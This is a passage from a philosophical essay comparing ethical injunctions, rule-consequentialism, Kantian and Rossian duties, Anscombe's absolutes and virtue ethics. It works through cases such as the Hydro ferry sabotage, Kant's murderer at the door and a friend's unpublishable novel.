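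Yudkowsky considers this objection himself, and his best reply is to ask, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" The robber has to estimate the size of the correction himself, and his desire to rob the bank may bias the estimate. Most people could find some reason to believe that they are more careful than average. In the table, a person who thinks her false-alarm rate is 0.2% when it is 2% will accept a gain about a tenth as large as the one she needs.

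He also appeals to his own experience. He writes that his "naive, idealistic ethical inhibitions" protected him from very deep mistakes, or helped him recover from them, when he had no idea he was making any. This is only one man's account, and he can't know what would have happened without the inhibitions. Still, a person can't correct a calculation for an error she doesn't suspect, while an inhibition may stop her anyway.

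He also replies that, in his experience, people who think they have become cleverer than ordinary morality always want it to be less strict. If they were simply correcting mistakes, we would expect some of their corrections to make it stricter, especially as modern life has become more complicated. He says he had to make his own rules much stricter than the ones he grew up with. This is a sensible test, but his sample is poor, because people who want permission to lie for a good cause have more reason to come and argue with him than people who have decided to lie less.

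He considers "Am I still dumber than my ethics?" a real question to ask about inherited ethics, and says the answer "isn't automatically 'Yes.'" But he thinks people shouldn't ask it when they are badly tempted.

It is harder to justify trusting the reasoning that picked the injunctions. Part of the justification is that people can do this reasoning in advance, like Hare's critical thinking, and can look at how a whole class of acts has turned out. This protects them from the temptation of the moment but not from prejudices that everyone around them shares. In many societies, a woman would have grown up with a firm rule against disobeying her husband, and could have heard plenty of stories about wives who disobeyed and met with disaster. If she had treated the rule as an injunction, she would have distrusted the thoughts that might have led her to reject it. Sidgwick wanted utilitarians to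 revise inherited rules for this reason. An injunction needs to be hard to break on the spot but open to criticism at other times, and Yudkowsky says much more about making injunctions hard to break than about keeping them open to criticism.

He also does not always rely on injunctions when he argues against a forbidden act. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he opposes unlawful violence against AI companies mainly because it would not stop the development of AI: "Even if you throw away all your morals, that doesn't make it work." That argument may persuade people who accept his forecast that violence would fail, but injunctions are meant for people who don't accept it.

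### The ferry *Hydro*

Philosophers often test moral rules with sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In Yudkowsky's version, a train is about to run over five people and the only way to stop it is to push someone in front of it. The dilemma assumes that the person deciding knows for certain that pushing will work and that nothing else will. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky suggests that because no human can be in that position, a person can agree that reliable beings should push and still refuse to push anyone herself.

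Yudkowsky then calls this answer a dodge. He thinks the world is unkind enough to force such choices on people, and points out that any legal system that jails the guilty must in practice accept jailing some innocent people too. He takes up a real case in *Ethical Injunctions*, right after proposing that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it's the right thing to do.

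In 1944 Germany was shipping heavy water from a captured plant in Norway to its scientists, who needed it for their work on a nuclear chain reaction. The shipment was to cross a lake on the *Hydro*, a civilian ferry. Knut Haukelid and three other men slipped aboard to sabotage it, and the ferry's watchman found them. Haukelid said they were hiding from the Gestapo, and the watchman immediately agreed to overlook them. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission, so he only thanked him and shook his hand. The ferry sank in the deepest part of the lake. Eighteen people died and twenty-nine survived.

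Yudkowsky says that this effectively ended the Nazi atomic weapons programme, but that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. He hopes never to face such a choice, but he concludes of Haukelid's decision, "I can't say a word against it."

Some of Yudkowsky's reasons for having injunctions apply to this case better than others. Haukelid was risking his own life, so self-interest does not obviously explain his choice. Uncertainty about the facts matters much more. If Germany was nowhere near a bomb, the saboteurs killed eighteen people for far less than they supposed, and someone acting on the best available information can make that sort of error. Yudkowsky knows this and still won't condemn the decision. One could defend him by arguing that even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb was terrible enough to justify the decision, but that defense lets high stakes override the rule,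 and most people who want to break an injunction will say their stakes are enormous too.

Yudkowsky accepts that his rules may have exceptions, and he doubts that he can endorse absolute injunctions that would hold whatever a person knew. In *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, he allows that someone might resist the temptations of power and still have no ethical choice but to take it, though they would face "a large burden of skepticism to overcome". He doesn't say how to tell when a person has overcome it.

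This leaves it unclear whether an injunction is an absolute prohibition or one that a large enough benefit could override. Yudkowsky discussed that question in *Prices or Bindings?*. One of his arguments for treating a rule as binding, as *Ethical Injunction* reports it, does not depend on people's reasoning being unreliable. A man who is planning a murder will confess it to a priest only if he expects the priest to keep it secret. If priests were known to break that secret to save a life, the man would not confess, and the priest would have nothing to reveal.

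The argument works only if other people can predict what the priest will do. A priest who broke the rule once without being found out would save a life and leave everyone else's trust as it was. This is Sidgwick's secret exception again, and a priest who thinks he can keep it secret may be wrong. The watchman's help on the *Hydro* also depended on trust. Resistance fighters could hardly expect such help for long if people came to think they would let their helpers drown.

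### Forecasters and functioning norms

In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander returns to the question of where these prohibitions come from. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and a "deontological bar" is his term for a firm rule on what people may do in pursuit of good results. He starts by asking why someone shouldn't assassinate an elected leader whose policies may kill thousands of people.

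Alexander gives two explanations. The more obvious is that the assassin may be wrong, and cause chaos or tyranny instead of a better government. The second applies even if he is a brilliant forecaster who has correctly foreseen an orderly succession. Far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than actually are, and he might take this as a sign that he is fooling himself. Even if he doesn't, Alexander thinks the only stable arrangement is for everyone to refuse to act on such forecasts, including the few whose forecasts are good. This goes further than the argument about unreliable minds, because it gives reliable people a reason to hold back too.

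So perhaps people should act only in ways that they could want everyone to act, a test that goes back to Immanuel Kant. This explains what is wrong with assassination, since every leader has some armed opponent who is sure that the leader is doing harm. But Alexander finds that the test fails in other simple cases. Abolishing armies would end war if every country did it, but it would be a disaster if Ukraine did it alone.

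Alexander tries to repair the test by asking whether a norm is already working. Nobody should then be the first to break a norm that people generally keep. Ukraine is allowed an army because other countries have them, while assassination is forbidden because it is rare and the authorities punish it. Brandt's Frenchman would also have to keep his heating at 50°F, since most of the English were complying. But Alexander recognizes that people who badly want to break a norm will look for signs that it has stopped working. He doesn't think that the several recent attempts to kill President Trump, or even a successful one, would license revenge killings, but he expects that somebody would think so. His only solution to this problem is common sense.

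The repaired test also permits too much. Alexander asks whether he may exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog to get readers to donate. There is clearly no working norm against mild misinformation online, so the test would let him, but he still thinks he shouldn't do it. His final version forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so that keeping it would mean cooperating with an enemy who breaks it. Under this version Ukraine can keep its army, but Alexander can't mislead his readers, because other bloggers' misinformation isn't aimed at him and he won't automatically lose if he is honest.

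Alexander thinks he would still have to be honest if honesty lost him 10% of his subscribers, but he admits that he can't say what percentage would excuse him, or whether he believes any would. He also notices that his reasoning might let someone take a job as a concentration camp guard because he expects to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Plenty of people are already taking the job, so the norm against it has broken down. To rule this out, Alexander would have to act as though everyone followed his rule when he knows they don't, and then he would have no answer about Ukraine.

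Another problem with "bad if everyone did it" is that it would rule out celibacy, which Sidgwick thought harmless as long as it is rare. The natural solution is to judge the policy "be celibate as long as enough others have children", just as a country could adopt the policy of disarming when its enemies do. But then the assassin can propose a conditional policy too, such as killing a leader only when this will bring in a better one. Everyone who wants to kill a leader will think that he meets that condition. Conditions such as whether an enemy has disarmed are safer, because other people can check them. Hooker's rule-consequentialism faces the same problem.

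Alexander's test therefore returns some of the decision to the person who wants an exception. He has to judge whether the norm is still working, who counts as his enemy and how much he would lose by following the norm. Yudkowsky wanted injunctions because people judge such things badly when they have something to gain.

### Should a prohibition depend on what people believe?

Alexander wrote his essay because of a quarrel among people who worry about AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible companies, which others regard as supporting evil. Some want a mass movement to stop the research, which others fear would attract violent people. He concluded that neither side was violating a deontological bar at the time.

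A writer who uses the name TFD replied in *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs* that there can't be a general bar against either activity, because nobody would object to helping a company that used AI to help puppies. The objection applies only if the company is likely to do great harm, and TFD thinks it applies only to people who believe the company is likely to do so, even if they don't believe their work is forbidden. If a person can break a bar just by being wrong about the effects of his work, TFD says, then the bar is "consequentialism in disguise". TFD thinks critics who believe that he has misjudged the company should tell him so, and not accuse him of breaking a rule that would bind him only if he shared their beliefs.

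One commenter objected that such rules are meant to override people's conclusions about results, including the conclusion that the rule is mistaken. Another said that "thou shalt not kill" helps hold a community together because it is short and clear, and that it loses this advantage once people add conditions about intentions and circumstances. TFD answered that hardly anyone takes the commandment literally. People drive cars knowing that they might kill someone, and don't think they have broken it. They accept a rule against murder, which already refers to intention. Similarly, a guest breaks a house rule by smashing a glass deliberately, but not by dropping it accidentally.

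TFD is right that intention belongs in many of these rules. But knowing that one is smashing a glass or saying something false is different from believing that the results will be good. A person usually knows whether she is lying, even if she has persuaded herself that the lie will help everyone. Judging whether a company will do great harm requires a forecast, and someone with a good salary there may sincerely get it wrong. If the prohibition applies only to people who expect harm, it will not stop that employee, and it would not have stopped the young revolutionary, who honestly expected to do good.

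That may be acceptable if the question is whom to blame, since an honest mistake can be a good excuse, but it is a serious defect in a rule meant to protect people from their own bad forecasts. Such a rule works better if it names an act people can recognise without predicting its results, such as lying, taking someone else's money or killing a person who has helped them. An injunction against working for a harmful company is hard to write this way, because an employee would have to forecast the company's effects to know whether the rule applied to him, and he can't be trusted to make that forecast.

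## Rules as part of what makes an act right

Hare and Yudkowsky value rules as protection against human error. Hare's archangel needs no rules, and Yudkowsky would not impose his injunctions on minds that estimate results accurately. Rule-consequentialists and defenders of duty-based ethics think that rules or duties also help determine whether an act is right. For them, breaking a promise can be wrong even if it does slightly more good than keeping it and the person who broke it estimated the results correctly.

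### Choosing a moral code

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley held an early form of rule-consequentialism. In a 1712 passage quoted in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he wrote that people should frame rules for the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". In Hooker's modern version, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Internalising a rule means letting it shape one's motives and habits, not just memorising it.

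Hooker includes the burden of teaching a code when he evaluates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* gives an example in which a simple code, A, would have a value of n once people accepted it, and a more complicated and demanding code, B, would have a value of n + 5. If the burden of getting people to internalise the code is 1 for A and 7 for B, A has a net value of n − 1 and B has a net value of n − 2. A is therefore the better code, although B would be better if teaching them imposed no burden.

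Hooker counts only the burden of teaching children who have no moral code yet. Otherwise, in a society that has brought people up to think women should be subservient to men, for example, the burden of changing their minds would count in favour of the sexist code. But it is unclear who the teachers are. If they already hold the ideal code, they must have learned it from someone. If they don't, it will conflict with what they believe, and the burden Hooker wanted to leave out will have to be counted after all.

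He specifies an overwhelming majority, perhaps 90%, because if everybody obeyed the code, it would need no rules about punishment, and the best code would leave them out to save the effort of teaching them. Any exact percentage is somewhat arbitrary. The philosopher Holly Smith also points out that a code's results depend on the beliefs of the other 10%, who may hold very similar views or sharply opposed ones.

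Hooker also gives some extra weight to the well-being of the worst off, though he regards the question as unresolved. Suppose an unequal code gives 10,000 people 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 people 10 units each, for a total of 1,010,000. A more equal code gives the smaller group 8 units each and the larger group 9, for a total of 980,000. The unequal code has the higher total, but if the smaller group's well-being counts double, the more equal code does, by 1,060,000 to 1,020,000.

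### What the code contains

Nobody has such figures for a real moral code, so Hooker argues from general facts about people. His code bans assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking because people need to be able to rely on one another. It requires parents to take special responsibility for their own children, even when strangers would gain more from the same time and money, because children do badly when nobody takes that responsibility. He also argues for favouring friends, because friendship is a large part of well-being and a rule of strict impartiality would endanger it.

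The code also requires people to help strangers, but only up to a point. Many utilitarians since Sidgwick have assumed that people can care strongly about a few others or weakly about everyone, but not strongly about everyone. If that is right, teaching complete impartiality would leave people with only weak concerns. Hooker therefore asks for sacrifices that add up to something significant over a whole life, and treats anything more as optional. He admits that "significant" is vague but thinks an exact limit would be too inflexible.

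Finally, the code includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters. It requires you to take someone's car without permission if that is the only way to reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent a meltdown, but not merely because you would get slightly more good out of the car than its owner would.

Under this code, the employee who left work early should tell her boss the truth, since no disaster is at stake. Telling the truth is right even if a lie would have had slightly better results. The rules she uses to decide are the same rules that make an act right, so following them can't lead her to act wrongly here. The code is also public and the same for everyone, so it doesn't allow Sidgwick's secret exceptions.

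### Rule worship, collapse and incoherence

Act-utilitarians found this hard to accept. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) adapted Mill's comparison with the *Nautical Almanac*. He imagined that the stars occasionally behaved irregularly, so that the almanac gave a ship's correct position only 99% of the time, while a long calculation from the original data was always right. Sailors in a hurry would still use the almanac, but a navigator who had done the long calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to prefer the almanac's answer. Smart thought that someone who keeps a moral rule in the corresponding case is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship".

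Smart's own example is a secret promise. A man dying on a desert island gets a friend to promise that his fortune will go to a jockey club. After being rescued, the friend could give the money to a hospital instead, where it would do more good, and nobody else knows of the promise. Smart says the friend should give it to the hospital, though he admits he would probably keep the promise out of habit.

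Smart agreed that a navigator who often makes mistakes should rely on the almanac, and that an act-utilitarian who suspects himself of bias should follow the rule. So he and Hooker disagree only about a person who has allowed for her own fallibility and still correctly concludes that breaking the rule is best. Smart asks what reason she still has to follow it.

Rule-consequentialists usually answer the rule-worship objection by pointing to the prevent-disaster rule, which keeps the theory from ever requiring an act that would lead to catastrophe. This reply doesn't resolve the jockey club case if the hospital would merely make its patients more comfortable. Hooker's code would then presumably require the friend to keep the promise, which is what Smart objected to. If the hospital would save a life, the prevent-disaster rule may override the promise, because Hooker counts a single death as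 a disaster serious enough to excuse breaking a minor promise.

But Hooker's rule to prevent disasters could apply on almost any day, because money can nearly always save lives somewhere. A debtor could withhold what he owes a rich friend and give it to a medical charity. Hooker's limit on how much people must sacrifice does not rule this out, since the debtor is giving away his friend's money. A rule-consequentialist can reply that nobody would lend money under such a code, so the best code would reserve the disaster rule for something like immediate emergencies. That is plausible, but it makes the rule much more complicated than "prevent disasters". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that what counts as a disaster may also depend on whether preventing it requires a lie, a theft or an assault on an innocent person. The philosopher Christopher Woodard argues that only some of the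 rules in Hooker's code specify reasons for acting. On his account, the disaster rule instead marks the cases in which the ordinary reason to prevent harm overrides other reasons.

Exceptions also lead to the objection that the theory collapses into act-consequentialism. If theft would do more good in some situation, a rule against theft with an exception for that situation seems better than the plain rule. With an exception for every such situation, the code permits whatever has the best results. Smart saw that the theory would collapse more directly if "do whatever has the best results" were one of the rules and settled every conflict.

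Hooker can answer both versions because he judges codes by what happens when ordinary people internalise them. People who had internalised only "do what is best" would be naive consequentialists and would face all four problems he finds in calculating. A rule against theft with fifty exceptions would be hard to learn, would tempt people to believe that an exception applied to them, and would leave everyone less sure that their property was safe. The same test rules out the assassin's policy of killing leaders only when this will bring in better ones.

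The reply to the collapse objection can be accused of incoherence, because if rules matter for their results, there seems to be no reason to keep one when breaking it would have better results. Hooker answers with the example of a woman called Sue, whose deepest moral motive is to act in ways she can defend impartially. She believes that following impartially justified rules is defensible, and that rule-consequentialism gives the best account of which rules those are. Since maximising the good is not her ultimate aim, she doesn't contradict herself by keeping a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good.

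Sue is consistent, but Hooker can't then argue for his theory from the premise that only results matter. He argues instead that the theory fits people's firmest moral convictions better than its rivals do and gives those convictions an impartial justification. Smart would not have accepted this argument, because he thought ordinary moral opinion was partly superstition and wanted philosophers to correct it. Hooker therefore gives someone who became a consequentialist for Smart's reasons no reason to adopt his theory.

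### When other people ignore the code

Hooker also has to account for a world in which most people have not accepted the ideal code. He imagines ten people on a ship's deck who see ten others fall into the sea. If everyone followed the best code, each would throw one lifejacket and all ten swimmers would have one. If you throw yours and the other nine people on deck do nothing, a code designed for general acceptance might seem to require no more of you. But the prevent-disaster rule requires you to keep throwing lifejackets, which is obviously the right answer.

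It helps less with burdens that become pointless. In 1965 the philosopher David Lyons objected that rule-consequentialism could unfairly require someone to keep making a burdensome sacrifice, such as one for the environment, when nobody else was making it and it did no good. Douglas Portmore later raised this objection against Parfit, who had come to defend a form of rule-consequentialism. Portmore argued that such a person has no sufficient reason to comply. Parfit replied that the rules should have good results at different levels of acceptance, and that one of them would be not to make sacrifices that "would do no good whatever".

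Brandt's Frenchman would welcome that exception, because keeping his room cold makes no noticeable difference to the war. Parfit would not let him use it, because he judged such acts by what people do together, and the English together are saving a great deal of fuel. So the exception has to cover a sacrifice that is useless because others have stopped making it, but not one that seems useless because each person's share is tiny. Although the Frenchman has an obvious motive to confuse the two situations, people can often check which one they are in.

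### Kant and the murderer

Kant would have rejected the search for better exceptions, at least to the duty not to lie. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked a German philosopher for holding that it is a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, notes that Kant had not published any such view, but Kant defended it in his reply to Constant. The householder can't keep quiet, because the murderer is threatening to kill him too unless he answers yes or no.

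Part of Kant's reply in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) concerns results. The friend may have slipped out of the house unseen, so if the householder lies, the murderer may leave and meet the friend in the street. If the householder says truthfully that he thinks his friend is inside, the friend may escape while the murderer searches the house, or neighbours may arrive and catch the murderer. Kant says a householder whose lie leads to the death is answerable for it, however unforeseen it was, but one who told the truth is not answerable for anything that follows.

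This argument is poor as a forecast, because telling the truth can go wrong as unpredictably as lying, and if the friend is very probably still in the house, the lie is much more likely to save him. But Kant is mainly making a claim about responsibility. In his view, duty required the householder to tell the truth and left him no choice, so the harm that follows is an accident and not a wrong he has done. This claim assumes that the duty has no exceptions, so it can't be used to prove that there are none.

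Kant bases the duty to be truthful on the claim that a lie wrongs humanity in general, because the liar does what one person can to make statements unreliable and contracts worthless. Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to the theologian Johann David Michaelis, who had used it in 1750. He also stresses that the essay belongs to Kant's philosophy of law. In his ethics, Kant held by the 1790s that people owe truthfulness to themselves, because untruthfulness corrupts them, and that this duty is also absolute. His strictness therefore doesn't depend on the argument about contracts.

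Kant considers a man who, when asked whether he intends to speak the truth, wants first to think about possible exceptions. Such a man, he writes, "is already a liar" in potential, because he doesn't recognise truthfulness as a duty in itself. This objection doesn't depend on human error. Hare's well-trained person keeps the rule because she is likely to misjudge the exceptions, but Kant would object to her belief that there are exceptions at all.

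### Duties that can outweigh each other

The British philosopher W. D. Ross agreed that duties don't get their force from results, but he denied that any of them always wins. He called them prima facie duties, meaning considerations that always carry some moral weight. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) lists seven:

- fidelity, or keeping promises
- reparation, or making up for wrongs one has done
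- gratitude, or repaying those who have helped
- justice, or matching happiness to merit
- beneficence, or doing good for others
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not harming others

Duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude arise from something that has already happened, whereas expected value depends only on what may happen next. Ross illustrates the difference in *What Makes Right Actions Right* by imagining that he could do as much good by keeping a promise as by helping someone he had promised nothing. He would not hesitate to keep the promise, but if only the amount of good mattered, he would have no reason to prefer doing so.

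Ross stipulates that the totals are equal after everything has been counted, which answers act-consequentialists who may say he has forgotten the damage to trust. Hare could still treat Ross's reaction as the product of a good upbringing, as he did with the reaction to the sheriff who hangs an innocent man. Hooker would agree with Ross that the promise should be kept, but would explain this by the benefits of a general rule, while Ross's reason is that he made a promise to this person. When Ross breaks a promise to relieve someone's distress, he does so because relieving distress is "more of a duty" in the circumstances, not because it would produce more good.

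### Forbidden whatever happens

Elizabeth Anscombe thought this kind of weighing gave in to consequentialism, a term she introduced in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (Anscombe, 1958). She complained that every well-known English moral philosopher since Sidgwick had left it open whether it might be right to have an innocent man executed. She included Ross, because he allowed that a large enough national interest could outweigh the injustice. The older Jewish and Christian ethic forbade some acts whatever the consequences, and she wrote that the point of this strictness was that "you are not to be tempted by fear or hope of consequences". In her view, philosophers now treated as a moral consideration what people had once recognised as temptation.

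She traced the change to Sidgwick's claim that people are as responsible for results they foresee as for results they intend. Her example is a man who supports a child and must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support. On Sidgwick's view, ending it this way is as bad as abandoning the child on purpose, so he has to weigh it against the disgraceful act, which may well seem less bad. Once he decides by weighing results, he can justify something much worse, as long as he reasonably expects little harm from it. If it turns out terribly, he can say he didn't foresee it.

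Anscombe held instead that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad acts, get no credit for the good consequences of those acts, and are not responsible for the bad consequences of good acts. This is close to Kant's view of the householder, and it removes much of the incentive to predict an act's consequences too optimistically.

Anscombe wrote that someone who thinks in advance that executing the innocent is open to question "shows a corrupt mind", and that she did not want to argue with him. She thought that someone who came to think so in the actual situation was only giving in to normal temptation. This will not persuade anyone who sincerely has the question, and Anscombe admitted that philosophy could not yet explain why a person needs to be just. Her list of forbidden acts, which includes sodomy as well as killing the innocent and betraying a friend, shows the risk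 in refusing to discuss such things. If no consequences can count against a prohibition, the suffering it causes can't count either. Hooker's theory at least gives people a way to argue that a rule should be dropped.

### Catastrophes

Anscombe thought results can affect whether an act is unjust. Taking a man's property is usually unjust, but it may not be if his machine is needed to divert a flood or stop a fire, so she would presumably let you take Hooker's car to the nuclear plant. She distinguished such acts from those that are unjust in themselves, such as punishing a man for something he clearly did not do.

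When she read the paper aloud, someone raised the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She answered that people who would make such a demand could hardly be trusted to keep the peace afterwards. She also objected that the example allows only two options, when the government might pretend to comply and arrange for the victim to escape. Kant could not have recommended this if it meant saying anything false. Both objections are good reasons to distrust such examples, and they apply to many real emergencies. If someone insists that there is no third option, she answers that a just man refuses to execute the innocent man.

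Threshold deontology is an attempt to avoid that answer without letting results decide everything. On this view, some acts are wrong even when they would do more good, unless the harm at stake is great enough. If the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives, killing him is wrong to save 999 people but permissible to save 1,000, which looks arbitrary. Defenders can make the boundary vague, as Hooker does with disasters, and the two theories may then lead to much the same decisions. But for Hooker the boundary depends on what would happen if people learned the rule, while for a threshold deontologist it depends on how serious the duty is.

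Under both, a person may overestimate the stakes because she wants to act, and so wrongly conclude that the act is permitted. Anscombe's absolute ban prevents this mistake, but it also forbids the act when her estimate is correct.

### The people who apply the rules

Rule-consequentialism depends heavily on facts about human minds. If children could learn endless exceptions without extra effort, and adults never abused those exceptions, Hooker's replies to the collapse objection would fail and the best code would permit every beneficial exception. Critics including McNaughton and Piers Rawling object that some moral rules hold necessarily, whatever people are like. Kant and Anscombe can agree, since on Kant's view even an archangel who foresaw everything would have no right to lie, and on Anscombe's it would have no right to have an innocent man executed.

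But people who apply these strict duties are as biased as anyone else. They don't need to forecast results, so their bias is more likely to affect how they describe what they are doing. Anscombe noticed this problem in Kant, who never considered that a lie might be relevantly described as anything other than "a lie". Her own prohibition has the same problem, because a government that badly wants a man dead may persuade itself that he is guilty.

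Kant's rule also allows misleading people with true statements. Timmermann repeats the French diplomat Talleyrand's remark that Cardinal Mazarin deceived people but never lied. An employee who left early could truthfully tell her boss that she had a great deal to finish yesterday, and let the boss draw the wrong conclusion.

Ross leaves more to individual judgement than Kant or Anscombe does. He has no formula for weighing one duty against another, so someone who wants to get out of a promise can give a little too much weight to a competing duty, and others will struggle to show her where she went wrong.

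## Virtue and trained judgement

Virtue ethicists agree with Ross that no formula can settle a hard case. They think people act well when they have good characters and enough experience to see what they should do in a particular situation. The approach goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Confucius and Mencius in China. English-speaking philosophers largely neglected it until the late 1950s, when Anscombe's attack on Sidgwick and his successors helped revive it.

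The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) uses honesty to explain what a virtue is. Someone who avoids cheating only because she fears getting caught isn't honest, however reliably she does so. An honest person treats the fact that something would be a lie as a strong reason not to say it. Her honesty also shapes what she notices and feels. She looks for honest friends and isn't amused by some stories about clever swindles. Few people have a virtue this fully. Someone who is kind in most situations may be less kind to strangers whose accent he looks down on.

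### Practical wisdom

Aristotle thought good impulses could do a lot of damage without practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he allowed that children can be naturally brave or generous, but he compared natural virtue without this wisdom to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. He distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which finds the means to any goal, good or bad. He also noticed that young people can be excellent at geometry without being practically wise, because they haven't learned from enough particular cases.

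A practically wise person knows how to bring about a benefit. She also knows what is good for people, so she doesn't assume that what suits her will suit everyone. And she can tell which features of a situation matter most, or when only one matters. All of this involves thinking about results, and virtue ethicists consider anyone who ignores them reckless. But they don't believe anyone could write a code that gives the right answer in every case and that people of any character could apply correctly.

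Building on this picture, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse proposed in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. The word "characteristically" excludes lapses, such as a kind man snapping at his child after two nights without sleep. For everyday use, Hursthouse drew rules from the names of virtues and vices, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable". English has far more common words for vices than for virtues, so most of these rules are prohibitions. The encyclopedia lists over thirty vices, including "calculating", "feckless", "tactless" and "pusillanimous".

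In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas explains how people get better at applying such words by comparing virtue with a practical skill. She contrasts a skilled pianist with someone who drives the same way to work every day. Neither has to think about each movement, but the driver only repeats a routine. The pianist began by copying a teacher, came to understand why the teacher played that way, and can now play pieces the teacher never taught her. Annas thinks honesty develops similarly. A child starts with what her parents tell her about lying. If she keeps trying to improve, she can eventually handle cases they never mentioned and explain her reasons.

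Hare's well-brought-up person also has trained responses, but Hare relied on critical thinking to judge whether those responses were good. On Annas's account, people gain that understanding through the practice itself.

The comparison is weakest on feedback. A pianist hears a wrong note at once, and most listeners would agree that it was wrong. Someone who has kept hurtful truths from her friends for twenty years may feel as practised as the pianist, yet may have been wrong nearly every time. Her friends can't tell her so because they don't know what she kept from them.

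### The friend's novel

Suppose a friend asks what you thought of her novel. You don't think any publisher will take it, and she is about to leave her job to write full time. If you wanted to compare expected values, you might set the value of vague praise at 0 and make guesses like these about telling her the truth:

| Outcome and its value | Tell her bluntly | Tell her carefully |
|---|---|---|
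| She is hurt (−10) | 100%: −10 | 100%: −10 |
| She keeps her job (+60) | 30%: +18 | 50%: +30 |
| The friendship ends (−30) | 20%: −6 | 5%: −1.5 |
| Expected value | +2 | +18.5 |

Bluntness is barely better than vague praise, and counting 3 units for your own embarrassment makes it worse. Telling her carefully is much better than either. So most of the value depends on how you tell her, and you can't include that in the calculation until you have thought of a careful way to do it and guessed how she would react.

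Using Hursthouse's rules, you would ask what an honest and kind person would do. Virtue ethicists argue that many conflicts between virtues are only apparent, such as the one here between honesty, which favours telling her, and kindness, which favours sparing her. A wise person knows that it isn't kind to hide a painful truth from someone who needs it, and your friend needs this one before she resigns. Honesty doesn't require you to list every weak chapter, because an honest person has a stronger reason to avoid lying than to say everything true. So you would probably talk to her soon, in private, with a few examples.

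Both methods lead to much the same conversation, but they treat your embarrassment differently. A utilitarian has to count it like anyone else's discomfort, and it may be the discomfort you are most likely to exaggerate. A wise person would hardly think of it as competing with a friend's livelihood. Virtue ethicists still have to forecast, though. You think your friend needs to know partly because you believe she might still change her plans, and if you are wrong, you may hurt her for nothing. Bias can also affect your choice of words. If you dread the conversation, you can easily persuade yourself that cowardly, vague praise is kind.

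### Virtue for the sake of results

A consequentialist can also recommend honesty and kindness, because people who have them do more good. Virtue ethicists don't define virtue by its results or by anything else they consider more basic, but the philosopher Julia Driver defines it by its results. *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck* (Hartman, 2015) explains that she counts a trait as a moral virtue if it reliably leads to good results in the world in question. Her definition doesn't mention practical wisdom, so a person with poor judgement could have a virtue if the trait did enough good. It also allows a trait to be a virtue in one world and a vice in another.

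Hartman wants to improve the account rather than abandon it, but finds that it has problems with admiration and luck. Luck is a problem because, on this account, a kind woman would lose a virtue without changing herself if the world changed so that kindness usually backfired.

Schubert and Caviola (2023), in *Virtues for real-world utilitarians*, are less concerned with defining virtue than with choosing which virtues to work on. They look for psychological obstacles that greatly reduce the good a utilitarian does and that she can realistically overcome. They arrive at six virtues:

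- moderate altruism
- moral expansiveness, or concern for distant people and animals
- a focus on effectiveness
- truth-seeking
- collaborativeness
- determination

Extreme altruism is not on the list. A woman who decides to give away all her extra earnings in effect taxes them at 100%, and she may lose interest in earning more. Schubert and Caviola think she would do more good by choosing her charities well, because the best ones do at least a hundred times as much good as a typical one, while someone who already gives a tenth of her income could increase her giving at most tenfold.

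They want utilitarians to have the ordinary virtues too, including honesty and kindness. But truth-seeking and a focus on effectiveness, as they describe them, are largely a matter of estimating results and acting on the estimates. Cultivating these two virtues therefore teaches people to calculate better, not to judge without calculating, as Aristotle's wise person learns to do.

*Deontology and virtue ethics as “effective theories” of consequentialist ethics* (Kulveit, 2022) gives virtue a larger role. In physics, an effective theory is a simpler approximation that is accurate enough for some purpose. Someone aiming an artillery gun with only a pocket calculator to help should use Newton's laws, because they would fail to work out the shell's path from quantum mechanics, even though it is the deeper theory. Kulveit thinks rules and virtues approximate consequentialism in a similar way.

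Kulveit argues for virtue on the grounds that people leave most of their important decisions to others, if their future selves count as others. He compares this with taking a noisy car to a garage. The owner doesn't know enough to tell the mechanic what to do, and if he asks only for the noise to stop, a reckless mechanic might remove part of the brake. The owner does better to find a mechanic with the right virtues. Similarly, Kulveit thinks an action's largest effect is often on the character of the person who does it. An organiser who divides his time among people according to how likely they are to join may turn himself from a thinker into a salesman.

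The comparison with physics has the same weakness as Mill's comparison with the almanac, because nobody can measure how accurate a virtue is. Kulveit concedes that ethics lacks the well-understood links that physicists have between their theories, and he doesn't think rules or virtues are the whole answer. He says he was most prone to confused calculations when consequentialism felt like the only sensible theory. He dislikes the term "naive consequentialism" because someone who has spent hours on a calculation is unlikely to think of himself as naive.

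A commenter on Kaufman's restaurant essay similarly suggested that explicit moral reasoning is useful when it informs a person's whole judgement, together with everything else she notices and cares about. It becomes dangerous when she acts on it directly, as when someone thinks, "A utilitarian would do this, and I am a utilitarian, so I will." The commenter advised people who have calculated what is best to try explaining in ordinary moral terms why it is good, since they may find they have missed something.

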